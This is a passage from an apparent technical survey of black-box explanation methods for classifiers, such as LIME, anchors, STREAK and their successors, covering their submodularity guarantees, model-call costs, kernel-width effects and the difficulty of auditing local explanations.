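For a simple limit of k parts, ordinary greedy has by far the best guarantee. Chen, Feldman and Karbasi also tested the algorithms on a photograph of a dog and a cat, which a network labelled "Bernese mountain dog" with a probability of 0.44. Each algorithm had to choose 10 of 25 superpixels. Residual random greedy selected the dog's whole head and reached the higher probability. Ordinary greedy selected the dog's nose, a little of its body and the cat's head. This is only one photograph, and ordinary greedy did better on many of the paper's other problems. Like Elenberg and colleagues, they warn that the image score may be neither weakly submodular nor monotone.

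Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, tried to remove this difficulty by designing a score that would be submodular. It adds up four terms:

- confidence, which is high when the network is certain about the visible regions
- effectiveness, which rewards regions that differ from one another
- consistency, which measures how closely the network's internal representation of the visible regions matches the target class or the whole image
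- collaboration, which measures how far the representation of the remaining image moves away from that target when the chosen regions are hidden

The last three terms use the network's internal feature vectors, so someone who receives only output probabilities cannot compute this score.

Ordinary greedy selection on a monotone submodular score reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value, and the paper claims this guarantee. Its proof assumes that each region is small and helps the explanation. For three of the four terms, it also assumes that the gain from a region is practically the same whatever else is visible, which rules out the interactions that cause the problem. The regions were not especially small either, since the researchers divided each bird photograph into 25, each covering 4% of the picture.

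The experimental results do not depend on the proof. On two face datasets and one bird dataset, the method improved deletion scores by an average of 4.9% and insertion scores by 2.5% over HSIC-Attribution, an earlier method that measures how strongly outputs depend statistically on masks. The gain was larger on 400 bird photographs that the network had misclassified. When the researchers revealed regions in order of importance, the network's highest probability for the correct species averaged 0.45, compared with 0.25 for HSIC-Attribution, an increase of 81.0%.

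### Faster searches without the submodular claim

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) dropped the claim of submodularity for LIMA, a successor to this method. In their paper, whose main title is also *Less is More*, they write that regions can be worth more together than separately and that distracting regions can lower the score. They keep the four terms but give by far the most weight to consistency and collaboration, and they defend the greedy search only by its results.

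LIMA ranks all the regions of an image, building the ranking from both ends. In each round it scores every remaining region and puts the best one next at the top. It then retests the eight with the lowest scores and puts the least useful one next at the bottom. Because each round fills two places, ranking 49 regions takes 805 evaluations of the score instead of 1,225. Most evaluations need two runs of the network, one on the chosen regions and one on the rest of the image, so the total is at most 1,660 runs instead of 2,500.

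In a test with ImageBind, a large network trained on images, sound and text, LIMA took 20 seconds per image and the ordinary greedy algorithm took 32. The greedy algorithm still gave the more faithful ranking, with an insertion score of 0.810 against LIMA's 0.746 and a deletion score of 0.126 against 0.128. Dividing each image into 100 regions instead of 49 raised LIMA's time to 158 seconds but its insertion score only to 0.749.

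Chen, Liang and colleagues report average improvements of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion over leading earlier methods across their experiments. They also compared LIMA with LIME on the faces and birds.

| Images | Measure | LIME | 2024 method | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-A (faces) | Insertion | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.585 |
| Celeb-A (faces) | Deletion | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| VGG-Face2 (faces) | Insertion | 0.619 | 0.671 | 0.684 |
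| VGG-Face2 (faces) | Deletion | 0.203 | 0.130 | 0.071 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | Insertion | 0.681 | 0.726 | 0.775 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | Deletion | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.056 |

Part of this advantage arises because STREAK, unlike LIME, optimizes quantities similar to the evaluation metrics. Its greedy search picks the region that raises the score most, which is close to what insertion measures, and its collaboration term is close to what deletion measures.

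Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, prove that the kind of score LIMA uses could never have supported the submodular guarantee. In simplified form, with G(X) for the network's response to the regions in X and U for the set of all regions, the score is

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X)

F is high for regions that produce the response on their own and whose removal destroys it. Gu and colleagues show that F cannot be submodular unless every region adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is visible. A region adds exactly as much to F when it comes first as when it comes last, because both cases compare the same images. Submodularity requires that a region's gain never increase as the set grows, so the gain would have to stay the same throughout. In the toy model, the grass adds 0.10 to F as the first part, 0.50 as the second and 0.10 as the third.

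PhaseWin, their own method, brings back a threshold similar to STREAK's. In each phase, it scores all the remaining regions and accepts the best one. It then sets aside regions whose gains fall below a fixed fraction of the best region's gain and re-evaluates only a few of the most promising. The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of regions, rather than with its square as in a full greedy ranking. An earlier paper on the method, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), reported over 95% of the faithfulness of greedy search with about 20% of the computation.

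That earlier paper based its guarantee on submodularity. The 2026 version instead assumes that regions fall into groups and that the first region from a group provides most of the group's gain. The toy photograph does not fit this assumption, because grass adds more to F once another part is visible. Real images may fit it better, and PhaseWin stayed close to greedy search in tests on classification, object detection and image captions.

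*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) still cites the 63% guarantee as a reason to select regions greedily, but acknowledges that a network's score may not be exactly submodular because regions interact. In that case the 63% guarantee no longer applies. A lower one that depends on γ could still hold, but only if adding a region never lowers the score.

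## Why the opaque model must be called, and how often

Running the opaque model takes most of the time in all the methods so far. A gradient shows from a single run how the output responds to every pixel, but computing one requires access to the network's internals. Without that access, every new piece of evidence about the model requires another call.

### Why outputs are the only evidence

If two opaque models give the same output on every input an explainer has tested, the explainer's evidence about both is the same. Its explanations of them must therefore also be the same, even if the models differ on every other input.

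An explainer that has called the toy model on every mask except the one showing only the body and the grass cannot distinguish the real model, which gives 0.80 there, from another that gives 0.20. LIME's weights for the real model are 0.50 for the head, 0.35 for the body and 0.15 for the grass. For the other model they would be 0.65, 0.20 and 0, so the one missing output determines whether the grass appears to matter.

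LIME fills such gaps by assuming that the parts' contributions add up, but testing that assumption takes more calls.

At a hundredth of a second per call, running the model on every mask of a photograph with 30 parts would take 124 days. LIME therefore draws masks at random, while anchors and STREAK use earlier outputs to decide what to try next.

### Counting the calls

The time an explanation takes is roughly

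number of calls × time per call + the explainer's own computation

For LIME, the user fixes the number of calls, N, in advance. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with N = 5,000 took under 3 seconds on a laptop, or at most 0.6 milliseconds per call. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around 10 minutes, or about 0.12 seconds per call if that also used 5,000 calls. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) reports that LIME took 0.028 seconds with 50 calls and 0.113 seconds with 500 on a forest of 100 trees, so each extra call added about 0.2 milliseconds.

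LIME can draw all its masks before the first call, so the model can process them in large batches. Each call also returns a probability for every class, so LIME can fit surrogates for all classes from the same calls, whereas STREAK has to search again for each label.

Anchors has no fixed number of calls. The 59 samples worked out earlier, for a rule that never fails and is tested only once, are a minimum. Occasional failures raise the number quickly. If a share p of the samples keep the label, the rule passes once the number of samples reaches about

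n = ln(1/δ) / [p · ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in KL-LUCB, and it measures how easily samples can tell p from τ. For τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Share of samples that keep the label | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 0.99 | about 120 |
| 0.97 | about 610 |
| 0.96 | about 2,660 |

A rule that barely qualifies thus takes about 45 times as many model calls to confirm as one that never fails. The search also has to compare many rules. With 30 parts and ten rules kept per round, the first round has 30 candidates and the second can have 245. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. When two candidates are almost equally precise, they suggest raising the tolerance or capping the number of samples.

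STREAK's calls follow from its algorithm. When a part arrives, STREAK calls the model once on that part alone, to update the highest single score, and once for each copy of its threshold routine. With k = 5 there are at most 7 copies at ε = 0.75 and 68 at ε = 0.1, so the upper limits for 30 parts are

30 × (1 + 7) = 240 calls at ε = 0.75

30 × (1 + 68) = 2,070 calls at ε = 0.1

Ordinary greedy selection needs only 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140 calls to the model to choose five of 30 parts. So for a short explanation, a single pass over the parts may not need fewer calls than five rounds of comparing those that remain.

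STREAK's single pass is more useful when k is large, because its number of calls grows only with the logarithm of k, while the number for greedy selection grows in proportion to k. To choose 80 of the 4,692 variables in the phishing data, greedy selection would fit 372,200 regressions. STREAK would fit at most about 66,000 at ε = 0.75, though the limit at ε = 0.1 is about 694,000.

STREAK's call limits are calculated as if it never stores the model's outputs for reuse. Storing outputs can avoid many calls, because many of STREAK's copies hold the same set. On the toy photograph with k = 2, ε = 0.5 and the order H, G, B, STREAK runs seven copies and could make 24 calls. Those calls would use only five different images, the same five that ordinary greedy selection needs.

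### The claim that STREAK is ten times faster

Elenberg and colleagues report a tenfold speed-up for STREAK over LIME, averaged across 40 runs over eight example explanations of the Inception V3 network. They attribute it mainly to the large set of altered images that LIME has to generate and classify.

The paper gives neither the ε that STREAK used in this test nor the number of altered images that LIME used, and the ratio depends heavily on both. The table shows LIME's calls divided by the upper limit on STREAK's calls for several settings.

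| LIME's calls | Ratio at ε = 0.75 | Ratio at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 20.8 | 2.4 |
| 15,000 | 62.5 | 7.2 |

A tenfold speed-up is plausible for some of these settings, but STREAK could take twice as long as LIME if LIME makes 1,000 calls and STREAK uses a fine grid of targets. A user could also make LIME ten times faster by cutting N to a tenth and accepting noisier weights. The speed-up is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how good each explanation is for a given number of calls, which the comparisons by eye do not provide.

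More calls don't always take more time. In a regression experiment comparing STREAK with local search, STREAK sometimes fitted more regressions but still finished sooner, because many of its regressions had few variables and were quick to fit. Image networks don't save time this way, since a picture with one visible region takes as long to classify as a complete one.

### The fewest calls that could be enough

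There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 parts out of 30. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, so identifying one set takes log₂ 142,506 = 17.1 bits, or at least 18 answers. Ten answers can form only 1,024 sequences, so if all sets were equally likely, a method with ten answers would identify the right one at most 0.7% of the time. Identifying 5 parts out of 100 takes 26.2 bits.

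This limit applies directly to any method that, like anchors, checks only whether the label stayed the same. A probability can carry more than one bit. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, work out how much more by treating explanation as communication over a noisy line. The message is the set of parts that matter, and each call delivers a little of it. They assume that the model's output for a mask z is

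Y = z · Φ + noise

where Φ is a list of weights, only k of them non-zero, and the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ². One call then carries at most

½ · log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits

where V is the variance, across all the possible explanations, of the total weight of the visible parts. If V is 15 times σ², each call carries up to 2 bits, so naming 5 of 30 parts takes at least 9 calls and naming 5 of 100 takes at least 14. If V equals σ², the minimums are 35 and 53.

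Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if identifying the right set takes more bits than the calls can carry, the probability of naming exactly that set falls towards zero as the problem grows. This holds for every decoder, their term for a procedure that turns outputs into an explanation. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, nor does choosing each mask in light of earlier outputs. They also argue that when the calls can carry enough bits, one decoder almost always succeeds. It fits a regression to every possible set of k parts and keeps the set that fits best.

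Both results concern long series of calls. To find a practical minimum, Karakaya and Ercetin estimate by simulation how much information a given number of calls provides, and take the smallest number that provides the required bits. Their estimate includes information about the sizes of the weights as well as about which parts have them, so reaching the required total is necessary but may not be enough.

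One test used 12 parts, of which 2 mattered, so there were 66 possible sets and identifying the right one took about 6 bits. The exhaustive decoder, which tries every set, went sharply from failure to success near the estimated minimum number of calls. Lasso, which LIME uses to select parts, needed more calls, and a plain regression on all 12 parts needed the most. When the number of calls is between what the exhaustive decoder needs and what Lasso needs, the outputs contain the answer but Lasso often misses it. Exhaustive fitting could sometimes replace further calls in that range. Finding 5 parts out of 30 this way requires 142,506 small regressions, which take computing time but no more calls.

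A second experiment varied the number of superpixels in a photograph of an astronaut. Karakaya and Ercetin replaced the classifier with a formula that adds up the brightness inside a rectangle over the face and then adds noise. They called the formula 300 times, fitted a ridge regression and compared its weights with the true ones. The correlation between the two stayed high while there were well under 150 superpixels, fell quickly after that, and dropped towards zero as the number passed 300.

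They interpret the collapse as the point where the explanation needs more information than 300 calls can provide, but much of it probably has a simpler cause. When there are more superpixels than calls, a regression on all of them has more unknown weights than equations. Identifying 5 superpixels out of 300 takes only 34 bits of information, about a ninth of a bit per call. The face does cover more superpixels as they get smaller, which raises the information needed, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. It still supports setting N well above the number of superpixels when using LIME's default settings on images, which keep every superpixel.

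In a third experiment, the output also depended on interactions between pairs of parts, and there was no random noise. The linear decoders kept making errors even when these interactions contributed less to the output than the individual parts. More signal could not remove these errors, because they came from the interactions.

None of these experiments used a real classifier, and the theory's assumptions limit how well it applies to one. Most networks always return the same output for the same input, so the "noise" in a real explanation is mainly the model's departure from a linear formula. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this departure as bell-curve noise, which they call the worst case. Each call to a real model could therefore provide more information, and the true minimum number of calls could be lower than their formula gives. They also treat all sets of parts as equally likely to matter,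 although neighbouring patches of a photograph often matter together. Finally, they count an explanation as a failure even if it correctly names four of the five parts.

### Bounds on finding a short rule

Any short rule that holds often enough can serve as an anchor, so the search need not find one correct set of features. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) prove an upper limit on the number of model calls needed to find such a rule. They assume that features are yes-or-no and that all combinations are equally likely. Let C(f) be the size of the smallest rule without exceptions for the model f, averaged over all inputs. For at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, their algorithm finds a rule with an exception rate of at most ε. The rule's length is at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/δ, and the number of calls is at most polynomial in these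 quantities and the number of features d.

The number of masks doubles with each added part, but the number of calls needed to find a good rule need not double. Still, the polynomial bound on calls is far too large to use as a practical limit. One step of the proof limits the depth of a decision tree to a multiple of C(f)²/ε⁹, and at ε = 0.05 the factor 1/ε⁹ is about 500 billion. The guarantee also need not hold for every input. An explainer that works with masks always explains the mask of all ones, which could be one of the exceptions.

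The paper's comparison with anchors is more useful in practice. Suppose a model's label depends only on whether two of the d features agree. Fixing either one alone gives a rule with a precision of 0.5, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. The simplest anchors search then can't distinguish the relevant features from the others, and may add all d − 2 irrelevant features to the rule. A beam search is less likely to fail this way. With 30 features, if it kept ten at random after the first round, it would have a 56% chance of keeping at least one of the two relevant features and finding the pair in the second round. Blanc and colleagues note that similar examples exist for beam search.

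Their algorithm instead chooses features by noise sensitivity, which is how often the label changes when each feature has a small chance of taking a new random value. With a 20% chance per feature, the label in this example changes 18% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers this to 10%, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 18%. The algorithm can therefore recognise one relevant feature before finding the other.

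There is no such shortcut for proving that a rule has no exceptions. A rule that fixes 5 of 30 parts leaves 33,554,432 masks, and the rule could fail on only one of them. Someone who can only call the model would have to try them all, which is why the exact checks of anchors described earlier require access to the model's internals.

### Why two runs of LIME disagree

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same input usually give different weights. The toy photograph shows how the number of calls affects this. With all masks equally likely, the standard deviation of each weight between runs is about

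2 × 0.139/√N

where 0.139 is the typical size of the surrogate's error. This is 0.028 for 100 calls and 0.009 for 1,000. Two parts whose weights differ by 0.02 could easily swap places between runs of 100 calls. Halving the variation takes four times as many calls.

The variation also depends on how well a linear formula fits the model. If the fit were perfect, every run with enough masks to determine the weights would agree. Disagreement between runs is therefore a sign that the model is not linear and was called too few times.

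Chugh and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on four tabular and two image data sets, with a budget of 500 calls, and compared the five highest-ranked features from each run. The average Jaccard overlap ranged from 0.65 to 0.77. Two lists of five that share four features have an overlap of 0.67, so two runs typically disagreed about one feature in five.

BayesLIME, which Chugh and colleagues use as a baseline, replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one that gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single number. If the ranges for two parts of the input overlap widely, another run might rank those parts in the opposite order. The user can then make more calls to the model until the ranges separate.

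A narrow range shows only that the calls were enough to estimate the best-fitting weight precisely. That weight can still describe the model badly, as the grass's weight does on the toy photograph.

### Choosing more informative masks

Random masks waste calls when they repeat what earlier ones have shown. BayesLIME therefore draws a pool of candidates and calls the model on those whose outputs its surrogate predicts with the least certainty. EAGLE, Chugh and colleagues' own method, also takes into account how close a candidate is to the original. It picks the candidates z with the highest values of

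π_x(z) · zᵀVz

where π_x(z) is LIME's weight for closeness and V is a matrix that records how uncertain the surrogate's weights still are.

Suppose the model has been called ten times, each time on an image with the head and body visible and the grass hidden. The regression can then estimate the sum of the head and body weights, but not each weight separately. If V started as the identity matrix and all ten calls counted fully, zᵀVz would be 0.10 for another such image and 0.52 for an image showing only the head. EAGLE would select the head-only image unless it was much further from the original.

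V depends on which masks the explainer has tried, not on the model's outputs. EAGLE therefore chooses its calls efficiently for fitting a linear formula, but its score cannot direct them to where the model departs from that formula.

Chugh and colleagues compared EAGLE with BayesLIME on 50 inputs from each data set. The table shows how many calls EAGLE needed to match the results BayesLIME achieved with 500 calls, and how long each method took with 500 calls.

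| Data set | Calls to match certainty | Calls to match consistency | BayesLIME (seconds) | EAGLE (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 390 | 70 | 14.56 | 8.16 |
| German | 340 | 180 | 23.63 | 15.61 |
| Adult | 310 | 240 | 17.27 | 10.46 |
| Magic | 310 | 110 | 31.29 | 26.72 |
| MNIST | 380 | 60 | 3.36 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 390 | 200 | 34.73 | 7.08 |

Certainty measures how much the calls reduced the overall uncertainty in V. EAGLE needed 22% to 38% fewer calls on this measure, and some advantage was to be expected because its score maximises a similar quantity. Consistency measures how well separate runs agree on both the signs and the ranks of the weights. EAGLE needed 52% to 88% fewer calls on that measure, although on some inputs it never matched BayesLIME.

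Plain LIME is much faster than either when the model runs quickly. On COMPAS, it took 0.113 seconds for 500 calls, while EAGLE took 8.16 seconds. In the time EAGLE needed, LIME could have called that random forest about 43,000 times, which would make its weights roughly nine times less variable. Careful selection is worthwhile only when calls are slow or expensive. If it saved 100 calls but added eight seconds of computation, it would save time only for a model that takes more than 80 milliseconds per call.

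### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors starts each search from the empty rule, even if it has just explained a very similar input. *MAnchors* avoids this by storing an intermediate rule, with a precision of about 0.8, from each full search. When a new input is similar enough to an earlier one, the method takes the earlier input's stored rule and replaces each condition with the closest match in the new input. The word "best" in one favourable review might become "nice" in another, or the superpixels showing one cat's ears might become those showing another's. The search then continues from the adapted rule, adding conditions until its precision reaches 0.95.

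The tests covered predictions of income, sentiment and image content.

| Task and model | Anchors (seconds) | *MAnchors* (seconds) | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 51% |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Sentiment, random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 32% |
| Sentiment, Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 | 58.70 | 87% |
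| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 47% |

In most rows, the time saved closely follows the samples saved, which confirms that calls to the model account for most of the running time. Savings were largest for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, they were 78% and 66% of the samples on two other text data sets.

The new rules are slightly worse. For Llama 3, the average length rose from 4.34 conditions to 5.39, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. A borrowed rule can contain conditions that suit the earlier input better than the new one, so the search has to add others to compensate. The method also saves nothing until it has stored enough rules, which took up to 100 inputs per category in these tests.

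Precision stayed nearly the same because the method still tests every final rule by calling the model on the new input. However, the tests were lenient, with δ set to 0.6, where Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. If δ is taken literally, a rule can pass a single test after 10 agreeing samples instead of 59. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same setting, but the reported times don't show how long either method would take with a 95% guarantee.

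### Explainers trained in advance

A more radical way to save calls is to train a second model to predict explanations. *MAnchors* contrasts its approach with a 2024 method of this kind by Covert and colleagues, which applies to explanations that assign weights, such as LIME's, but not to rules. Once trained, the second model can produce weights for a new input without running the opaque model on any altered version of it.

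A trained explainer calls the opaque model during training, to create examples to learn from, rather than for each new explanation. If it learned from LIME explanations of 10,000 inputs, with 1,000 calls each, training would take 10 million calls. It would save calls over LIME only after explaining more than 10,000 further inputs, and the owner would have to repeat much of the training whenever the opaque model changed. Training an explainer can be worthwhile for a service that explains millions of decisions by a stable model, but not for someone investigating a few surprising decisions.

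Training the explainer on noisier examples could take less computation, because random errors tend to average out over many inputs. But the explainer learns how the opaque model usually treats inputs of a certain kind. Users often most want explanations for inputs that the model treats unusually, and the predicted weights for those inputs could be wrong without any sign of it. Checking the weights for such an input would require calling the opaque model on altered versions of it.

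## What a local explanation covers

One explanation can take thousands of calls to the model, so it would be useful if it also held for other inputs. LIME, anchors and STREAK are all local methods, but "local" means something different for each.

The region a LIME explanation covers depends on the kernel width, which sets how fast altered inputs lose weight with distance from the original input. The weight never reaches zero, so the region has no boundary, and the user sees no sign of how far the explanation applies.

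An anchor's conditions state its region, so anyone can check whether a new input belongs to it.

STREAK uses only versions of one photograph with some superpixels hidden. The superpixels it selects do not exist in any other photograph, so its result does not apply to other inputs, even a second picture of the same dog.

### How kernel width changes LIME's weights

The toy photograph shows how much the kernel width can matter. Suppose an altered image with h hidden parts gets the weight exp(−h/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. LIME's software uses this formula for tables, with h as the number of columns that have moved to a different bin. Fitting the linear surrogate to all eight masks gives:

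| Kernel width | Weight of an image with one part hidden | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The head ranks first with a wide kernel and the body with a narrow one. A narrow kernel in effect compares the whole photograph with the three images with one part hidden. Hiding the body lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.35, while hiding the head lowers it by only 0.15 because the body and the grass together still give 0.80. A wide kernel also counts images with most parts hidden, where the head makes a large difference. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but a user who sees only the weights cannot tell which comparison they reflect.

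For tables, the software's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. At that width, a row whose bin has changed in every column still gets a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. LIME's default explanations of tables are therefore not very local. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, point out that this default has no stated justification in the software.

Choosing a much smaller width can instead shrink the explanation's weights to nearly zero. When Gaudel et al. used a width of 0.1 to explain a random forest trained on wine data, LIME gave every column a weight of zero. The cause is probably the ridge penalty. At that width, a row with one changed column counts about 2 × 10⁻²² as much as a row with none, so the data barely counteract the penalty. On the toy photograph, with 1,000 images and a width of 0.25, the penalty would similarly shrink the body's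 weight from 0.35 to about 0.01.

Researchers disagree about whether a narrower kernel makes the surrogate fit better. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that as the kernel widens, R² falls and repeated runs agree more closely. The fall in R² matches the usual reasoning that a smooth curve looks straighter over a shorter distance. Gaudel et al., however, found that locality and fidelity seemed to conflict. Binning may explain the difference. A line fitted to the original numbers has a slope to estimate however small the region is, but once LIME has divided the columns into bins, nearly all of the closest rows have the same mask, so the surrogate has almost no variation to fit.

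### Weights that vanish or change sign

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, show that kernel width can distort even the explanation of a linear model. They used the function f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ on ten-column data, so the first two columns have effects of equal size and the other eight have none. With a width of 1, LIME gave the first two columns weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second column's weight disappeared, although the function was the same.

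One version of LIME divides columns into bins but measures distance between the original numbers. For a linear model, a column's weight is then the average output inside the explained row's bin minus the average output outside it, with closer rows counting more. For example, suppose the model is f = 10x and the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An explained value of 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67.

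| Kernel width | LIME's weight for x |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 |

The model's output always rises with x, yet at a width of 0.5 the weight is negative. The explained value lies in the upper part of its bin, so a narrow kernel gives more weight to values just above the bin than to values below it. The average output outside the bin is then higher than the average inside. For data with mean μ and standard deviation s, an explained value ξ and a bin from q₋ to q₊, the weight is zero when

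ν² = s² · (2ξ − q₋ − q₊)/(q₋ + q₊ − 2μ)

provided the right-hand side is positive. In the example this gives ν² = 0.48, or a width of 0.70.

The released software avoids this failure because it measures distance by counting changed bins. The kernel then affects how much each bin counts but not which values appear inside it. For a linear model, the weights do not depend on the kernel's width, though for other models they can. Garreau and von Luxburg later analyzed the released software and found that a weight can still cancel out at certain widths.

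Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) also prove that the surrogate's prediction usually differs from the model's at the explained row, even when the model is linear and the sample is large. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from the size of the weights, and they found no principled way to choose the kernel width.

### Reusing one explanation for similar inputs

Ras and colleagues see LIME's local surrogate as an advantage over methods that compute a new heatmap for every image. They write that a practitioner needs only one LIME model for each set of similar inputs, and that this is most useful when the data vary little. But they note that it is unclear whether a LIME explanation applies to an unseen input.

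The anchors paper uses the word "not" to argue against reusing a local explanation for another input. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a favourable review that contains "not bad", but the same word counts against a very similar sentence that contains "not good". Each explanation may be accurate close to its own sentence.

Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage. Even if the model is almost linear near an input, people may judge distance differently from LIME's formula and apply the explanation to inputs that are too far away. Anchors avoid the problem because a rule that requires both "not" and "bad" clearly does not apply to the second sentence.

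Whether a local explanation can be reused for another input depends on the type of input. A surrogate for a photograph has one weight for each of the photograph's superpixels, and those weights don't apply to another photograph, which has different superpixels. In a table, two rows that share a bin on every column can share an explanation, since LIME explains them alike anyway. But twelve columns with four bins each make 16.8 million combinations, and few pairs of rows will match on every column. Reusing an explanation for rows that don't match is risky. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME explanations to every test row regardless of distance, the explanations predicted the model's label correctly for 66% to 81% of rows, depending on the data and the model.

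The claim by Ras and colleagues is therefore reasonable only if someone has first established which inputs count as similar. LIME does not establish this, but a separate test can.

### How much data it takes to check explanations

A company that explains its decisions has a reason to make the explanations look good, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect explanations that do not match the model. They define a local explanation of a classifier f at an input x as a pair (R, g), where R is a region containing x and g is a simple classifier meant to imitate f inside R. For an anchor on numeric data, R is a box and g always returns the same label. For LIME and gradient explanations, they treat R as a small region and g as a linear classifier.

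They measure two properties of each explanation:

local loss = P(g(z) ≠ f(z), given that z is in R)

local mass = P(z is in R)

where z is a random input from the real data. An explanation needs both measures because either is easy to perfect alone. If R contains only x, the loss is zero but the explanation is useless. If R contains every input, g would have to replace the model. The locality of an explainer, written λ, is the smallest local mass among all its explanations, so a low λ means that some regions are tiny.

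The auditor in their theorem receives n random records, along with the model's decision and the explanation for each. The auditor cannot choose the records or run the model. The auditor must estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some limit γ, such as 10%.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other records that fall inside its region. If the region has a mass of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 records will contain about one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor there are a classifier and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, unless n exceeds

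c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the permitted error and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The required data therefore grow almost in proportion to 1/λ. An auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, each with only a few records. The proof rules this out by constructing models for which a handful of records in a region provides no information about whether the explanation is good.

They also describe an auditor that succeeds with roughly 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) records, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the tolerances for the loss limit and for the final estimate. With γ = ε₁ = 0.1, the second term is 1 million for λ = 0.01 and 100 million for λ = 0.0001.

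Regions can easily be much smaller than that. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another. The classifier gives the inner and outer spheres one label and the middle sphere the other. Any linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or have a region with a mass of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, this is less than one in a billion. The region has to be this small because the sphere is curved, and a linear classifier fits well only where the sphere looks almost flat.

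Anchors for tabular data cover more. In the anchors paper, average coverage ranged from about 1% of test rows for a neural network predicting re-arrest to 29% for a model of bad loans. At 1% coverage, a typical anchor's region would contain about 100 of 10,000 records. But λ depends on the smallest region, and a rule with nine conditions might cover almost no one. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that an anchor's region has extremely low probability under the real data distribution, because it consists of photographs with other pictures pasted over them.

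LIME poses a more basic difficulty, because it reports no region. An auditor would first have to ask the company to state one.

The theorem does not apply to an auditor with more access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest a third party that can see the full model or its training data, and leave open what kind of access would be enough. Running the model on chosen inputs would help a great deal, because the auditor could create inputs inside a region instead of waiting for records to fall there. Then 59 matching labels in a row would be enough to support a 95% rule. But the local loss refers to real data, so an auditor who generates inputs inside a tiny region has to guess which of them could occur in practice. Anchors and LIME also rely on such guesses.

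An explanation could pass the audit and still be misleading, because it can match the model's predictions while naming the wrong feature, as in Rudin's COMPAS example.

### Choosing a representative set of explanations

A user can learn more about a model by reading several explanations. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues introduce SP-LIME (submodular pick), which chooses the explanations to show a user who has time for only B of them.

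SP-LIME first explains every input in a collection. If w_ij is the weight of feature j in the explanation of input i, the overall importance of the feature is

I_j = √(Σ |w_ij|), summed over all inputs i

SP-LIME scores a feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all explanations. A word with a weight of 0.3 in three explanations scores √0.9 ≈ 0.95, while one with a weight of 0.4 in a single explanation scores √0.4 ≈ 0.63. The value of a chosen set of explanations is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of them. SP-LIME builds the set one explanation at a time, always adding the one that increases this value the most.

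This value is monotone and submodular, unlike the image scores that STREAK maximises, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies. The guarantee covers only how much of the important vocabulary the chosen explanations mention, not whether any of them holds for new inputs. Since the formula ignores the signs of the weights, "not" would count as covered once the user had seen it in "not bad", and its opposite weight in "not good" would add nothing to the value. SP-LIME also requires many model calls, since explaining 1,000 inputs with 5,000 calls each takes 5 million calls before the selection begins.

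The anchors version of submodular pick chooses the rules that together apply to as many validation inputs as possible. The greedy method is again guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total, which here is the number of inputs covered by at least one chosen rule. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on boosted trees that predict re-arrest. A randomly chosen explanation covered 4.8% of test rows on average, while ten explanations chosen by submodular pick covered about half. Each rule keeps its own precision guarantee, but for the other half of the rows the user knows only that no rule applies.

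### Trust regions

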